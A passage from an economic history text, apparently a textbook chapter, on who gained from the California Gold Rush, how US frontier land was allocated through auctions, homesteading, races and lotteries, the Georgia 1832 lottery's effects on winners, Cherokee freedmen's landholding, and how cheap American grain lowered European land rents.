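The historian Ralph Mann, whose work Daniel Cornford summarises in Rawls and Orsi, found a similar division in local records from 1860 for the mining towns of Grass Valley and Nevada City. Only one miner in ten reported any property, while half the businessmen reported more than $1,000. Just 3 per cent of the miners counted in these towns in 1850 were still there ten years later.

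### Wages outside the mines

Workers who did not mine could still gain from the gold, because employers had to pay them enough to keep them from leaving to dig. The army needed carpenters, teamsters and clerks even while its soldiers were deserting, and Margo's study uses 5,753 wage records from its payrolls between 1847 and 1860. He adjusted them for the season, the location of the fort and the type of job, so that a change in whom the army hired would not look like a change in wages.

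A common labourer earned $1 a day before the rush and $7.17 in 1849. Adjusted for prices, his pay rose about sixfold. By 1852, after migrants had arrived in large numbers, his real pay had fallen around 40 per cent from that peak, but in 1860 it was still 3.7 times its 1847 level.

The exact size of the rise is uncertain. Margo based his figure for late 1848 on one San Francisco labourer whose pay had quadrupled. His price index covers wholesale goods but not housing, and rents in a town full of newcomers probably offset part of the increase. But wages for craftsmen and clerks followed the same pattern, so the rise and fall are not in doubt.

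Employers had to pay so much at first because workers could not reach California quickly. Margo estimates that a 10 per cent rise in wages brought only about 2.4 per cent more working-age men in the first months, but about 26 per cent more by 1852. For a year or two, therefore, the labour of workers already in California was a scarce complement to the gold.

The lasting increase in wages is more surprising, since a gold rush is temporary. Margo argues that wages had been low before the rush because California belonged to the Mexican economy. The rush connected it to the northern United States, where pay was much higher. Newcomers found good farmland and a good port, and investors followed them. Between 1850 and 1860, manufacturing capital per person grew thirteenfold, from almost nothing. Gold alone was not enough to cause this transformation, since the later rush to the Yukon did not have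 the same effect on southern Alaska.

By 1860, Californian wages were close to the American average, so a labourer who arrived from Ohio that year gained little. The large long-run increase was relative to what people in California had earned before the gold rush. Margo estimates that labourers whom the army listed as Mexican earned less than half as much as others in similar jobs.

### Did the shovel sellers get rich?

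According to a popular saying, the people who got rich in a gold rush were the ones selling shovels. James Rawls, in his introduction to *A Golden State*, agrees that the best chance of success lay in "mining the miners" and names Levi Strauss, the chocolate maker Domingo Ghirardelli, John Studebaker and Philip Armour as people who understood this.

People remember these four because they succeeded. Suppose 1,000 people each put $1,000 into a store, and 990 lose everything while ten make a profit of $50,000 each. The storekeepers as a group have lost $490,000, but anyone who studies only the ten surviving firms will conclude that storekeeping was a sure way to wealth. Clay and Jones avoid this bias because their census records include ordinary people, but their result covers everyone outside mining, from carpenters to lawyers, and not storekeepers alone. Mann's comparison is more exposed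 to the bias, because a shopkeeper who went bankrupt before 1860 and moved away or went back to digging does not appear among the businessmen.

The merchant Samuel Brannan led the Mormons in California. He collected 30 per cent of the gold his fellow Mormons found, supposedly to build a shrine, and used the money to stock a store he co-owned at Sutter's Fort. In May 1848 he walked through San Francisco waving a bottle of gold dust and shouting about the discovery. This would have been foolish for a miner, because every new arrival reduced his take, but Brannan stood to gain because he had goods for sale beside the route to the mines.

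Other merchants soon arrived. Anyone with a tent and some flour could open a store at a mining camp, and many of the companies that sailed from the East brought goods to sell. At first, traders could buy gold from Native miners at absurdly low prices, sometimes an ounce of gold for an ounce of cloth. By the autumn of 1848, competition had raised the earnings of Native workers in the mines to the equivalent of $20 a day, as much as white miners made.

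Importers took a bigger risk, since a voyage round Cape Horn lasted five to eight months. Margo's index of wholesale prices fell by 40 per cent between 1850 and 1851, then rose by 31 per cent the following year. A merchant who paid $50 for goods that sold for $100 in San Francisco, and $30 to ship them, would expect to make $20. If prices fell by 40 per cent while the ship was at sea, he would get $60 and lose $20. A rival whose cargo arrived a year later might do much better.

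These price swings don't show what proportion of merchants failed, but they make steady riches unlikely. Shovels are also a poor example of a scarce complement, because any port in the world could send more. Selling them was extremely profitable in May 1848, but by 1851 shovel sellers, much like miners, faced many competitors.

Shipping was another complement to mining with an uncertain payoff. The sea passage from the East Coast cost $300 to $1,000 in 1848 and 1849, when many American workers earned less than $300 a year. But crews deserted in San Francisco, as navy crews did, and owners left hundreds of ships to rot in the harbour. These ships earned fares from only one voyage and were then worth little more than their timber.

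### Town lots, water and mills

It was harder to add land in San Francisco than to open another tent selling shovels. The town was the natural place to unload goods for the mines, and its population grew from 459 in 1847 to 34,000 in 1852, but land near the wharves was limited. The price of a lot could double in a day. Growth enriched whoever already owned the best sites, as with Ricardo's farmland.

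Miners also needed water, first for their cradles and then for sluices, long troughs that trapped gold as a stream washed dirt through them. Many claims were useless without it in the dry months, so Jackass Gulch suspended its work rule until the water came. By 1857, companies had built 4,405 miles of canals, ditches and flumes for about $12 million. A company with the only ditch on a hillside could charge miners heavily, but it was left with a worthless ditch if the claims below ran out before it had recovered its costs.

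Some companies diverted whole rivers to reach the gold in their beds. In 1853 they spent $3 million diverting nearly 25 miles of the Yuba River. A single project could employ 260 men, few of whom could have paid for it themselves.

The deepest gold was locked in quartz, so miners needed shafts to reach it and heavy machines called stamp mills to crush the rock. People with capital at first wasted it on these mines, although the need for machinery should have favoured them. Maureen Jung, also writing in Rawls and Orsi, counts 79 mining and water companies that incorporated in California in 1851 and 1852. Promoters praised their own mines in newspapers without mentioning that they owned shares. British investors put in nearly $10 million. Stamps wore out within months, imported machines did not work, and much of the gold the companies produced went on lawsuits. Few of these corporations ever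 paid a dividend. In the terms of the model, distant shareholders had overcrowded the quartz mines, and by 1853 outsiders had stopped investing.

Investors captured much more of the gains from the Comstock Lode, a rich deposit of silver and gold that Californian prospectors found in 1859 in what is now Nevada. The San Francisco banker William Ralston and his agent William Sharon noticed that ore was worthless until it was milled. They lent money to independent mills, then used their influence over the mines to cut off the mills' ore. When the owners could not repay the loans, Ralston and Sharon took over the mills, combined them into one company and kept the shares for themselves.

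Insiders who influenced a mine's decisions and owned the whole mill could now profit even when the mine's ordinary shareholders did not. If a mine's ore was worth 100 after milling and cost 40 to dig, a milling charge of 20 left 40 for the shareholders, while a charge of 50 left them 10. The insiders gained by having the mine pay the higher charge to their mill. In the 1870s, four Irish immigrants took control of several Comstock mines and set up a similar mill of their own. When shareholders sued for fraud, the four successfully argued that the arrangement was industry custom.

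Whenever a company called for more money, shareholders had to pay or give up their stock, and insiders timed these calls to move share prices. In 1874, traders on San Francisco's main mining exchange bought and sold more than $260 million of stock, while the Comstock produced $22.5 million of metal. The fight for control of the mines ruined even Ralston, an insider.

Ordinary miners became employees. Quartz companies in the early 1850s paid about $100 a month and had no trouble finding men willing to give up their independence. At Grass Valley in 1869, several hundred miners went on strike over dynamite, whose fumes they thought harmful, and over a drilling method that needed one man instead of two. Many of them were skilled immigrants from the tin mines of Cornwall, and their skill was the complement that employers were trying to do without.

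### Knowledge as a gain from the race

Umbeck's model holds technology fixed, so it leaves out the growth in mining knowledge that Clay and Wright credit to free access. Clay and Wright trace this growth from one deposit to the next in their chapter of the volume edited by Cole and Ostrom.

Californian miners started with knives and pans and moved within two years to cradles, sluices and mercury, all of which miners elsewhere had used before. The Comstock needed new methods because its ore bodies were so large that the tunnels collapsed. In 1860 a German engineer who had come to California in 1851 filled the space with interlocking timber frames as the men dug out the ore. Two years later Almarin Paul, a veteran of 1849, adapted a Californian mill to grind the ore and separate its silver. In Colorado, where gold was chemically bound to sulphur, investors recruited a chemist from Brown University.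 He studied smelting in Europe, built a works in Colorado, and from 1871 used a process that his firm kept secret for 33 years.

Columbia College opened a school of mines in New York in 1864, and by 1893 the United States had more mining students than any European country except Germany. In 1882, U.S. government geologists published a study of Leadville, Colorado, that mine operators called "the miners' bible".

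Better methods let companies work poorer rock at a profit, which in effect created new deposits. Between 1889 and 1909, the average copper content of Arizona's ore fell from 10.3 to 4.4 per cent, while the state's copper output grew ninefold. Chile, the world's largest copper producer until the 1880s, was still mining ore with 10 to 13 per cent copper around that time, but its output was stagnant.

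The early miners could not capture much of this gain. Suppose a better sluice raises output in the imaginary valley to 25L − 0.1L². Each miner's take rises by $5 at first, but under open access more men arrive until there are 230 and each earns $2 again. The improvement raises lasting profits only where an owner can limit entry, such as a deep mine with a legal title. Gold Rush veterans took their skills to many such places.

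Clay and Wright acknowledge that free mining led to lawsuits, duplicated effort and environmental damage, which was especially severe where companies washed away hillsides with jets of water, and they do not claim that it was efficient. They also doubt that another country could get the same result by starting a gold rush, since the American economy was already inventive in the 1850s.

Good mining experts were among the clearest beneficiaries because they remained scarce. Clarence King, the first director of the United States Geological Survey, became famous for exposing a fraud in which swindlers had planted diamonds in the ground. According to a friend, he never charged less than $5,000 to look at a mine. From 1886, Australian mine owners paid high salaries to bring in engineers and metallurgists from Nevada and Colorado.

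## Giving away frontier land: sales, races and lotteries

California's miners decided who could hold a claim because no government was there to do it. For farmland, American governments usually set the rules, and they tried many over the nineteenth century. They auctioned land, let squatters buy the plots they lived on, gave farms to whoever came first, and held races and lotteries.

The rule for handing out land also determines how people compete for it. The government keeps the money people bid at an auction, but it receives nothing from the fast horses and lost working days that settlers spend on a race.

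| Rule | Who could take part | What it cost to win | Where the rent went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Anyone with enough money | The winning bid | The government, if bidders competed |
| Preemption Act, 1841 | Squatters on federal land | Settling early, then paying for the land | Shared between government and squatter, with some lost |
| Homestead Act, 1862 | Nearly any adult who had not fought against the Union | $10 and five years on the land | Settlers, minus their losses from coming early |
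| Oklahoma land runs, from 1889 | People who qualified for a homestead | Speed, then living on the land | The fastest, minus what all the racers spent |
| Oklahoma lottery, 1901 | Adult citizens who headed a household | A trip to register, luck, then living on the land | A lucky few, with most or all of it lost in travel and time |
| Georgia lottery, 1832 | White men who had lived in Georgia for three years | 12.5 cents, luck and an $18 fee | Winners, and people who bought their claims cheaply |

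### Auctions and squatters

An auction captures the rent for the government only if enough people can afford to bid. After a lottery in 1827, Georgia auctioned the odd-shaped plots left over from its survey, with no minimum price. They fetched an average of $2.19 an acre, according to figures cited in *Up from Poverty?* (Bleakley and Ferrie 2013). The sales usually took place in the state capital, and most buyers seem to have been dealers or people assembling larger holdings. A farmer without cash or credit could not bid, even if he would have used the land better.

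Many settlers avoided auctions by moving onto land before the government had surveyed it. The Preemption Act of 1841 made this legal and gave them the option of buying the land later. The Act protected squatters from losing newly cleared fields to richer bidders, but it also rewarded people for arriving first.

### Why free land was not free

The Homestead Act removed the purchase price but still rewarded settlers for arriving first. Anderson and Hill (1990), in *The Race for Property Rights*, argue that settlers offset the benefit of free land by claiming it too early, before it could support a decent living.

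Suppose a plot will become profitable in 1880, when a railroad arrives. From then on it will earn its holder a total of $600 more than he could make elsewhere. Before 1880 he has to haul his grain a long way, so he earns $100 less than he could elsewhere in 1879, $200 less in 1878 and $300 less in 1877. The table ignores interest.

| Family arrives at the start of | Losses before 1880 ($) | Gain from 1880 ($) | Net gain ($) |
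|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 1879 | 100 | 600 | 500 |
| 1878 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| 1877 | 600 | 600 | 0 |

Someone who already owned the plot would wait until 1880 to farm it. A homesteader who waits until then will lose it to a family that comes in 1879, which will lose it to one that comes in 1878. The race ends with a family that arrives in 1877, endures three lean years, and gains nothing overall. Farming the plot too early uses up the rent, as too many men working the same ground did on the goldfields. At an auction, competition would have led the winning bidder to pay the government about $600, and the winner would have left the plot empty until 1880.

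Charging for the land reduces this waste. If the family has to pay the government $200, as it might under preemption, it ends up $100 ahead if it arrives in 1878 but $200 behind if it arrives in 1877. Settlement therefore starts about a year later, and the government collects the $200.

The race uses up the whole gain only if all the rivals are alike. A hardier family that loses half as much in each early year needs to arrive only just before the others, in 1877. Its early losses then total about $300, so it keeps the other $300 of the gain. Many real settlers presumably gained in this way, while others misjudged the land or the weather. A large share of homestead claims never led to a title, and a family that gave up in its third year had already taken most of the losses without getting the farm.

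### Speculators and railroads

Some claimants avoided the lean years by buying their plots before the five years were up, which the law allowed after six months at first and after fourteen months from 1891. In a forest, a claimant could get title this way and sell to a timber company. Allen and Leonard (2021), in *Late Homesteading*, cite a historian's report that people paid $400 for forest land worth $20,000. Very little of that rent was lost to early farming. The claimant and the company split the rest, and the claimant's share depended on whether he knew what the trees were worth.

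The historian Paul Gates argued that free land often failed to create small farms because settlers had too little capital. In his account, which Bleakley and Ferrie summarise, "frontier estate builders" outbid settlers, outmanoeuvred them or bought them out. A speculator who bought a settler's claim captured a windfall only if he paid less than its full value, but a settler who needed cash for seed might have sold for much less. Bleakley and Ferrie also cite evidence that the share of landless farm workers in the Midwest was similar in 1860 and 1880, although the Homestead Act took effect between those years. This is consistent with Gates's argument, but it could also mean that free land kept landlessness from rising.

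Railroads received about a third as much federal land as homesteaders. The railroads also raised the value of farms along their tracks, which encouraged more people to rush there. A squatter found to be living on railroad land could stay, and the government gave the company land elsewhere. Anderson and Martin (1987) describe the mid-century shift from auctions to grants as a move to political allocation, with large areas going to favoured groups. Lobbying for a grant is another way to spend resources on winning land without making it more productive.

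### Settlement as a way to hold territory

The economist Douglas Allen replies that the government wanted settlers to come early. In *Establishing Economic Property Rights by Giving Away an Empire* (2019), he argues that the United States had only a weak hold on the West in 1862. The Civil War was under way, and the Confederacy, foreign powers and Native nations all challenged federal control. Settlers and railroads could occupy the land and secure federal ownership, which later allowed the government to sell some of the land.

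In the example, a family also holds the land for the government during its three lean years. If 1,000 families each lose $600, the race costs them $600,000. If garrisoning the same district would have cost the army $1 million, free land was the cheaper way to hold it. Taxpayers save money because the settlers and the people whose land they occupy bear the losses.

Officials behaved as if occupation mattered most. The Homestead Act excluded anyone who had fought against the United States. The General Land Office, which ran the system, was lenient with squatters who had broken its procedures, but treated filing a claim without intending to live on the land as serious fraud. Allen and Leonard also find about four waves before 1900 in which homesteads came first and cash sales followed. Allen's theory predicts this pattern, but sales might also have followed because early settlers attracted shops,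 roads and buyers.

The theory explains twentieth-century homesteading less well. About 69 per cent of homesteads date from 1895 to 1930, when no army threatened the West. Allen and Leonard suggest that the government now feared it might one day lose a lawsuit over the great deal of land it had taken from Native nations under duress or in breach of treaties. If farms already covered the land, a court would probably order compensation instead of its return. Using land records from sixteen western states, they report that late homesteads were concentrated on the land most open to legal challenge. But the land the government had recently taken was also the land it had most recently opened to settlers, so some of this pattern would have appeared without any such plan. *Why the Rush?* (Allen and Leonard 2026) sets out the military and legal arguments at book length.

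Free land may also have done lasting economic harm. *There's No Such Thing As Free Land* compares places along the 1862 frontier, and on either side of former tribal boundaries beyond which homesteading was banned. Areas with more homesteading have lower incomes and property values today. Allen and Leonard likewise report that early homesteads remain less developed after 140 years than land the government sold, because the farms impeded later commercial building. Neither comparison can refute Allen's argument about security, though. If homesteaders secured a whole region, the neighbouring land that the government sold was safer too, so comparing the two leaves out the benefit they shared.

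### Races and a lottery in Oklahoma

In the Oklahoma land runs, the government set a day and hour for the start, so settlers could not legally claim land by arriving years early and had to race for it instead. Allen and Leonard (2019), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, studied more than 73,000 claims from five runs and a lottery. People raced faster where the land was better or travel was easier, as one would expect if they were spending part of the land's value on getting there first.

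The more people joined a land run, the less of the rent was left after their costs. If 100 plots are worth $600 each and 300 people each bear $200 in costs for a horse, travel and lost wages, those costs equal the land's entire $60,000 value. If only 120 people come, their costs total $24,000 and $36,000 is left. Popular histories describe enormous crowds, many of whom went home with nothing. *How many rushed during the Oklahoma land openings?* (2020) checks these accounts against land grants and census records and finds that they greatly exaggerate the numbers. The runs may therefore have wasted less than is commonly thought.

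In 1901 the government used a lottery to open land in south-western Oklahoma where the Kiowa, Comanche, Apache and Wichita had been living. It offered 13,000 plots of 160 acres, and about 170,000 people registered. Bleakley and Ferrie (2010) describe the rules in *Shocking Behavior*. Winners chose plots in the order they were drawn, and newspapers valued the best choices at $20,000 to $40,000. The first winner in one district picked a thin strip around the edge of a planned town. People far down the list often did not bother to claim a plot. Married women could not enter, and several women who married soon after winning lost their land.

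The draw itself cost almost nothing, but most people had to travel to Oklahoma to register. If the average plot was worth $1,000, the prizes came to $13 million, or $76 per entrant. Anyone whose fares, lodging and lost wages came to more than that could expect to lose money. *The Costs of Free Land* (Bohanon and Coelho, 1998) compares Oklahoma's lottery with its runs and suggests that entrants together spent more than the land was worth. Some may have overestimated their chances or enjoyed the trip.

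### The Georgia lottery of 1832

Georgia ran its lotteries much more cheaply. After corruption scandals over land in the 1790s, the state wanted a visibly fair method, and it distributed almost three quarters of its territory by lottery. In 1832 it gave away land in the north-west that belonged to the Cherokee, whom it expelled in 1838.

County officials wrote down the names of eligible men and sent them to the state capital. About 85,000 name slips went into one drum. Another drum held 18,309 slips describing plots, mostly of 160 acres, and over 66,000 blanks. Officials drew from both drums at once, so chance decided both who won and which plot he got. Women could enter only in special cases, such as widowhood, and the state excluded Native Americans and all Black people, enslaved or free. About 97 per cent of eligible white men took part.

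The entry fee was 12.5 cents, so entrants paid at most about $10,600 in total. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that an average plot was worth at least $375, which would make the prizes worth nearly $7 million in total. Entrants therefore spent very little of the land's value competing for it. The state gave up revenue that an auction would have raised, and the scattered ownership seems to have hampered land use well into the twentieth century.

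Winners paid $18 to register their claim and could sell it straight away, without farming the land or even seeing it. Many probably did, since the Cherokee were fighting eviction in court and winners could not legally occupy the land until 1838. Those who sold early may have accepted a low price because nobody knew how long the wait would be, leaving part of the windfall to the buyer.

### Winners eighteen years later

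A lottery that nearly everyone entered is unusually good evidence of a windfall's effects, because winners and losers should have been alike beforehand. Bleakley and Ferrie had a published list of winners but none of losers, so they searched the 1850 census for men who, in the three years before the draw, had a child born in Georgia and none born elsewhere. They found 14,306 men, of whom 1,758 matched exactly one name on the winners' list. They added up the value of each man's land and of the people he enslaved.

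Winners were on average about $750 richer than losers, or almost $600 richer when compared with men of the same surname. The difference was close to the median wealth in the sample and to the estimated value of the prize, and it equalled about five years' pay for an unskilled labourer. But the gain was uneven. The poorest third of winners were essentially as poor as the poorest third of losers, while winners were about $200 ahead at the median and more than $500 ahead higher up. Winners were somewhat more likely to own at least one enslaved person, but no more likely to own land worth $100.

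Matching by name produces errors. To check for them, Bleakley and Ferrie looked for the winners' names among similar families from South Carolina, who could not have entered the lottery. They found matches a quarter as often as in Georgia, so many of their "winners" may have been other men with the same name. Such errors probably make the average gain look smaller than it was. The matched South Carolinians were not significantly richer than their neighbours, which suggests that name matching did not create the result. An early draft, which used a different sample and counted only land, found a gain of $62, too small to distinguish from zero.

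### Why the poorest group did not shrink

Many economists would have expected the poor to gain most. If a farm needs $500 for animals, tools and food until the first harvest, a labourer with $50 who cannot borrow may never start one. Economists call this a poverty trap. With $500, he could farm, earn more and stay out of poverty. If such traps had been common in Georgia, a far smaller share of winners than losers should have ended up poor.

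Bleakley and Ferrie think the prize was probably large enough to start a farm. A plot of 160 acres was enough for one, many men in their sample farmed with less wealth than the plot was worth, and a winner could sell the plot and buy cheaper land further west. About half the winners had registered their claims by the end of 1837, and those who ended up poor were no less likely to have done so.

A drought or the financial panic of 1837 could ruin a small farmer, but such bad luck seems too rare to explain why the poor lost their gains. Disasters would have had to strike about 15 per cent of poor men every year to wipe out 95 per cent of the group's gains within 18 years. At that rate, about 80 per cent of poor men would have had almost nothing a decade later. Among the men Bleakley and Ferrie traced from 1850 to 1860, the figure was below 30 per cent.

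They think it more likely that people differed in their ability to hold on to wealth. Some may have been impatient, bad at managing a farm, or too fond of risk. The data cannot separate these explanations, and poor winners may also have had good reasons to spend. A man who used his prize to feed his family properly for ten years benefited greatly, even if he had no wealth left by the 1850 census.

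The comparison also does not follow individuals. For example, three losers might have $0, $500 and $3,000, and three winners might have had the same amounts without their prizes. If the poorest winner rises to $1,000 while the middle one loses everything, the winners end up with $0, $1,000 and perhaps $3,500. The bottom of the distribution looks unchanged, although the lottery lifted one man out of poverty and another fell into it. Bleakley and Ferrie acknowledge that they cannot rule out large gains for some men who would otherwise have been poor.

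The Georgia result is therefore good evidence that a single large payment can fail to reduce the number of poor people two decades later. It is much weaker evidence about regular payments, which a recipient can't lose all at once, or about schooling or insurance. It also doesn't show the effects of a grant to a whole population, which would change prices and wages too. The recipients studied were white fathers in a slave society, and they won a disputed claim to somebody else's land.

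### Children and grandchildren

Bleakley and Ferrie (2015), in *Shocking Behavior*, followed the same families for almost fifty years and found no sign that the windfall benefited winners' children or grandchildren. Winners had slightly more children than losers, by 0.13 to 0.18 on average, but were no more likely to send them to school. Their sons were no wealthier than losers' sons in 1860 or 1870, and no more literate or better employed in 1880. Winners' grandchildren were no more literate than losers', and slightly less likely to be at school.

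Some fathers did value education. Wiley Webb, an illiterate farmer who lived with his parents, won a plot in a separate lottery for land thought to contain gold. He sold it within days for $10,000 and said he would educate his children. Five or six years later, an acquaintance reported that Webb was doing so and had also bought a small farm and two enslaved people. Another Georgia farmer's surviving accounts show that school cost $2.50 to $4 a quarter for each child, which a typical winner could have afforded for years.

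The result for sons' wealth is less certain than the one for schooling. Splitting the windfall equally among the children would have given each about $140, and Bleakley and Ferrie cannot reliably exclude a gain of that size in 1870. They can exclude the larger gain expected if the money had grown at much more than 3 per cent a year. The Civil War could have erased a gain by 1870, since it destroyed fortunes held in enslaved people, but they found no gain in 1860 either, although they could trace only 3,306 sons to that year.

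In the same sample, fathers with 10 per cent more wealth tended to have sons with about 1.3 to 2.8 per cent more. Since winning the lottery did not produce the same pattern, much of this link probably comes from things other than money that families pass on, such as skills, habits or connections.

### Freed slaves in the Cherokee Nation

The Cherokee rebuilt their nation in Indian Territory, now part of Oklahoma, where some of them held Black people in slavery. The nation sided with the Confederacy in 1861. After the war, the United States forced it to accept its former slaves as citizens, and every citizen could claim unused land by fencing and working it. In *Free Land and Black Property Ownership*, Miller (2010) used this policy to study what might have happened if freed people in the South had received land. The table shows the share of male household heads who owned a farm in 1880.

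| | Black (%) | Not Black (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cherokee Nation | 67.8 | 70.4 |
| Rural South | 12.3 | 52.1 |

The racial gap was 2.6 percentage points in the Cherokee Nation and 39.8 in the South. Black farmers owned an average of 25 acres in the Cherokee Nation, about two thirds as much as other farmers there, and nine acres in the South, 17 per cent as much as white farmers. Cherokee freed people also had more livestock than Black southerners, and in 1900 they were still ahead in home ownership and occupation.

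The comparison depends on freed people in the two places having been similar before 1866, because they were not assigned there by lottery. Miller shows that slaves could own almost nothing in either place and that the Cherokee leadership had not wanted to give freed people citizenship. At a Senate inquiry in 1885, witnesses described segregation, unfair trials and poor schools in the Cherokee Nation much like those in the South. The land policy therefore did not simply reflect greater goodwill. But the Cherokee Nation had plenty of unclaimed land, whereas planters already owned much of the South's best land. Part of the difference may come from the abundance of land rather than from how the law treated freed people.

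Freed people in the Cherokee Nation got seed and tools as well as land, with help from a federal general, John Sanborn, whose men also stopped others from driving them off their claims. The Southern Homestead Act of 1866 offered land in Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana and Mississippi, but without most of this help. Applicants had to travel to a land office, usually in the state capital, and often had to pay a surveyor to find their plot. Mississippi had no land office until August 1868. Crops failed, and white neighbours were hostile. By October 1869 only about 4,000 Black people had applied, some 3,000 of them in Florida, where the authorities had promised rations to those who fenced ten acres. Many lost their homesteads. Seed, food and physical protection were scarce, and a legal right to a farm was of little use without them.

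A lottery winner in Georgia also faced few of the legal barriers that had kept freed people poor. If a white man there was still poor in middle age, his own habits or abilities may have been part of the reason, as Bleakley and Ferrie suspect. A freed person in 1866 was poor because the law had forbidden him to own anything. Land could therefore make a much bigger difference to freed people, who had been capable of farming all along. Even so, about a third of Black household heads in the Cherokee Nation had no farm in 1880, so Miller's averages do not show that access to land helped everyone.

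The Cherokee policy also gave citizens a continuing right to land. A man who lost his farm could fence another plot, and he could sell only to another citizen, which kept outside speculators away. A Georgia winner who sold cheaply or went bankrupt had no second draw. The Cherokee right lasted until Congress moved to break up the nation's land in 1898, so the lead Miller finds in 1900 may owe as much to three decades of open access as to freed people's first farms.

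## Cheap grain and the landowners of Europe

New farms on the American frontier lowered the value of farmland in Europe, because the tenants of landowners in places like Norfolk and Brandenburg sold their wheat in the same market as the homesteaders. Historians call the influx of cheap overseas grain the "grain invasion" and usually date it from about 1870.

Britain was the European country most open to cheap imported grain. A Corn Law of 1815 had banned imports of wheat whenever the British price was below 82.5 shillings a quarter. Robert Peel's government repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, and by 1849 only a nominal duty of one shilling remained. *The Distributional Consequences of Trade* (Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg, 2024) traces the effects.

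| | 1846 | 1871 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British wheat imports (million quarters) | 1.4 | 9.0 | 15.8 |
| Share from the New World | 17% | 43% | 95% |

The price of wheat relative to livestock products such as meat, milk and wool was on average 15 per cent lower in 1846–71 than in 1815–46, and another 26 per cent lower over the next three decades. This lasting shock came much more slowly than a gold strike.

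Steamships cut Atlantic freight rates by about 70 per cent between 1840 and 1914, and after the Civil War railways connected the Midwest to the ports. The economic historian Paul Sharp argues that cheaper transport, the usual explanation for the grain invasion, cannot fully explain it, because American supply was also expanding.

Cheaper transport and new farmland together lowered the price of wheat in Europe. Suppose wheat sells for 100 in Liverpool and costs 50 to ship there, so the American farmer receives 50. If transport falls to 30 and nobody can plough new land, the farmer receives 70 and the English buyer saves nothing. But if settlers keep opening new farms until the farm-gate price is back to 50, wheat in Liverpool falls to 80 and the buyer gets the whole saving. Because free land was plentiful, much of the gain from railways and steamships therefore went to people who ate bread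 in Europe.

### Why rent takes most of the loss

Suppose an English field grows wheat worth 100, of which 75 pays for labour and 25 goes to the landlord. These are the shares that Heblich and colleagues use for grain land. If the price of wheat falls by 19 per cent, the crop is worth 81. The labourers can look for work in a town, so the farmer still has to pay them close to 75. That leaves about 6 for the landlord, roughly three quarters less than before.

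Actual losses were smaller because the landlord could let the field as pasture, which needs fewer workers, and wages might fall a little once some labourers had lost their jobs. But he could not switch the land to manufacturing. *The Heckscher-Ohlin Model between 1400 and 2000* (O'Rourke and Williamson, 1999) makes the same point with a model in which land is useful only for growing food, capital only for manufacturing, and workers can move between the two. In this model, when food gets cheaper, rents fall by a larger percentage than the price of food, while wages change by a smaller percentage.

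Tenants often lost before landlords did. If the lease in the example fixed the rent at 25, the farmer had only 6 left to pay it with, and lost 19 a year until he renegotiated or went bankrupt. Fixed rents had favoured tenants during the price revolution, when prices were rising, but hurt them now that prices were falling. Farm bankruptcies were worst in the areas best suited to wheat.

### The wage-rental ratio

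Economists compare the returns to labour and land with the wage-rental ratio, which is wages divided by land rents. It measures how much land a worker could rent with his pay. If an English labourer earns £30 a year and an acre rents for £2, the ratio is 15. If the rent falls to £1.50, the ratio rises to 20. For an American who earns £60 where an acre rents for £0.50, the ratio is 120, and it halves to 60 if rents double.

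The Swedish economists Eli Heckscher and Bertil Ohlin explained why trade should bring the ratios of wages to land rents in Europe and America closer together. America had a lot of land and few workers, so it exported food, which takes a lot of land to produce. Europe had many workers and little land, so it exported manufactures. Trade therefore raised the demand for land in America and reduced it in Europe, so the wage-rental ratio should fall in America and rise in Europe.

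*Factor Price Convergence in the Late Nineteenth Century* (O'Rourke, Taylor and Williamson, 1996) finds that the ratio of wages to land rents rose sharply in the Old World and collapsed in the New. American settlers who still held their land when rents rose gained from this change, much as Ricardo would have expected, while labourers who arrived after the free land had gone did not. Landowners are usually richer than labourers, so the same forces should narrow inequality in Europe and widen it in America. *Globalization and Inequality* (O'Rourke, 2001), a survey of the evidence, concludes that trade and migration did have these effects.

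The trade in silver and spices had never affected European landowners in this way. O'Rourke and Williamson argue that before the eighteenth century ships mostly carried goods that the importing continent could hardly produce. English estates grew no pepper, so cheap pepper could not lower their rents.

### Grain, emigration and industry

A rising wage-rental ratio does not prove that cheap grain caused it, because other changes had the same effect. Some 60 million Europeans sailed to the New World in the century after 1820, which made labour scarcer in Europe and more plentiful where they landed. Europe also accumulated machinery, which raised the demand for workers. Many historians think that new technology tended to save land in Europe and labour in America. America was also running out of new land to settle.

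O'Rourke and colleagues try to separate these causes with statistical estimates and simulations. The simulations represent a whole economy as a set of equations for farms, factories and households. Researchers can change grain prices while keeping the population fixed, or remove the emigrants while keeping prices fixed, and see what happens to wages and rents. The working-paper version, *Land, Labor and the Wage-Rental Ratio*, attributes the change partly to converging commodity prices and partly to migration, capital, the vanishing frontier and technology.

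Real wages also converged. O'Rourke and Williamson (1992), in *Were Heckscher and Ohlin Right?*, attribute at least half of the convergence between British and American wages to commodity prices becoming more equal. Williamson, O'Rourke and Hatton (1993), in *Mass Migration, Commodity Market Integration and Real Wage Convergence*, find that prices and mass migration were the two forces that mattered between 1870 and 1910, and that America's industrial rise partly offset them.

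Because of that offset, the contributions of prices and migration can add up to more than 100 per cent of the narrowing. If the wage gap narrowed by 10 points, prices might account for 6 and migration for 8, while American industry widened the gap by 4. So if prices explain at least half of the narrowing, migration can still explain more than the remainder.

Industrial growth is harder to separate from trade, since factories made the goods that Europe exchanged for food. European wages fell relative to land rents for centuries, until the trend reversed early in the nineteenth century. *From Malthus to Ohlin* (O'Rourke and Williamson 2002) finds that opening to trade mattered as much for this reversal as the Industrial Revolution. But the reversal came decades before large shipments of American wheat, so the grain invasion can only have strengthened a trend already under way.

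O'Rourke and Williamson contributed to all four studies, so the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate teams would be. The results also depend on how well the equations describe the economies of the time.

### Wheat parishes and grass parishes

Heblich and colleagues instead compare places within one country. Eastern England is dry, warm and low-lying, which suits wheat, while the west and Wales are wetter and hillier, which suits grass. If cheap grain did the damage, the east should have suffered more. Damage from emigration or industrial growth would be less likely to follow the boundary between good and bad wheat land.

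The study covers more than 10,000 parishes from 1801 to 1901. It measures their suitability for wheat by climate and soil, so that farmers' own choices do not affect the comparison, and allows for distance from coalfields, London and Manchester. Before repeal, population grew at similar rates in the parishes more and less suited to wheat. By 1901, population in the more suited parishes was about 18 per cent lower, and property values about 24 per cent lower, than if they had kept pace with the others.

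These are relative losses. If property values in the west rose from 100 to 150, those in the east could have risen from 100 to 114 and still been 24 per cent behind. Property values also include houses and factories, so they do not measure farm rent alone.

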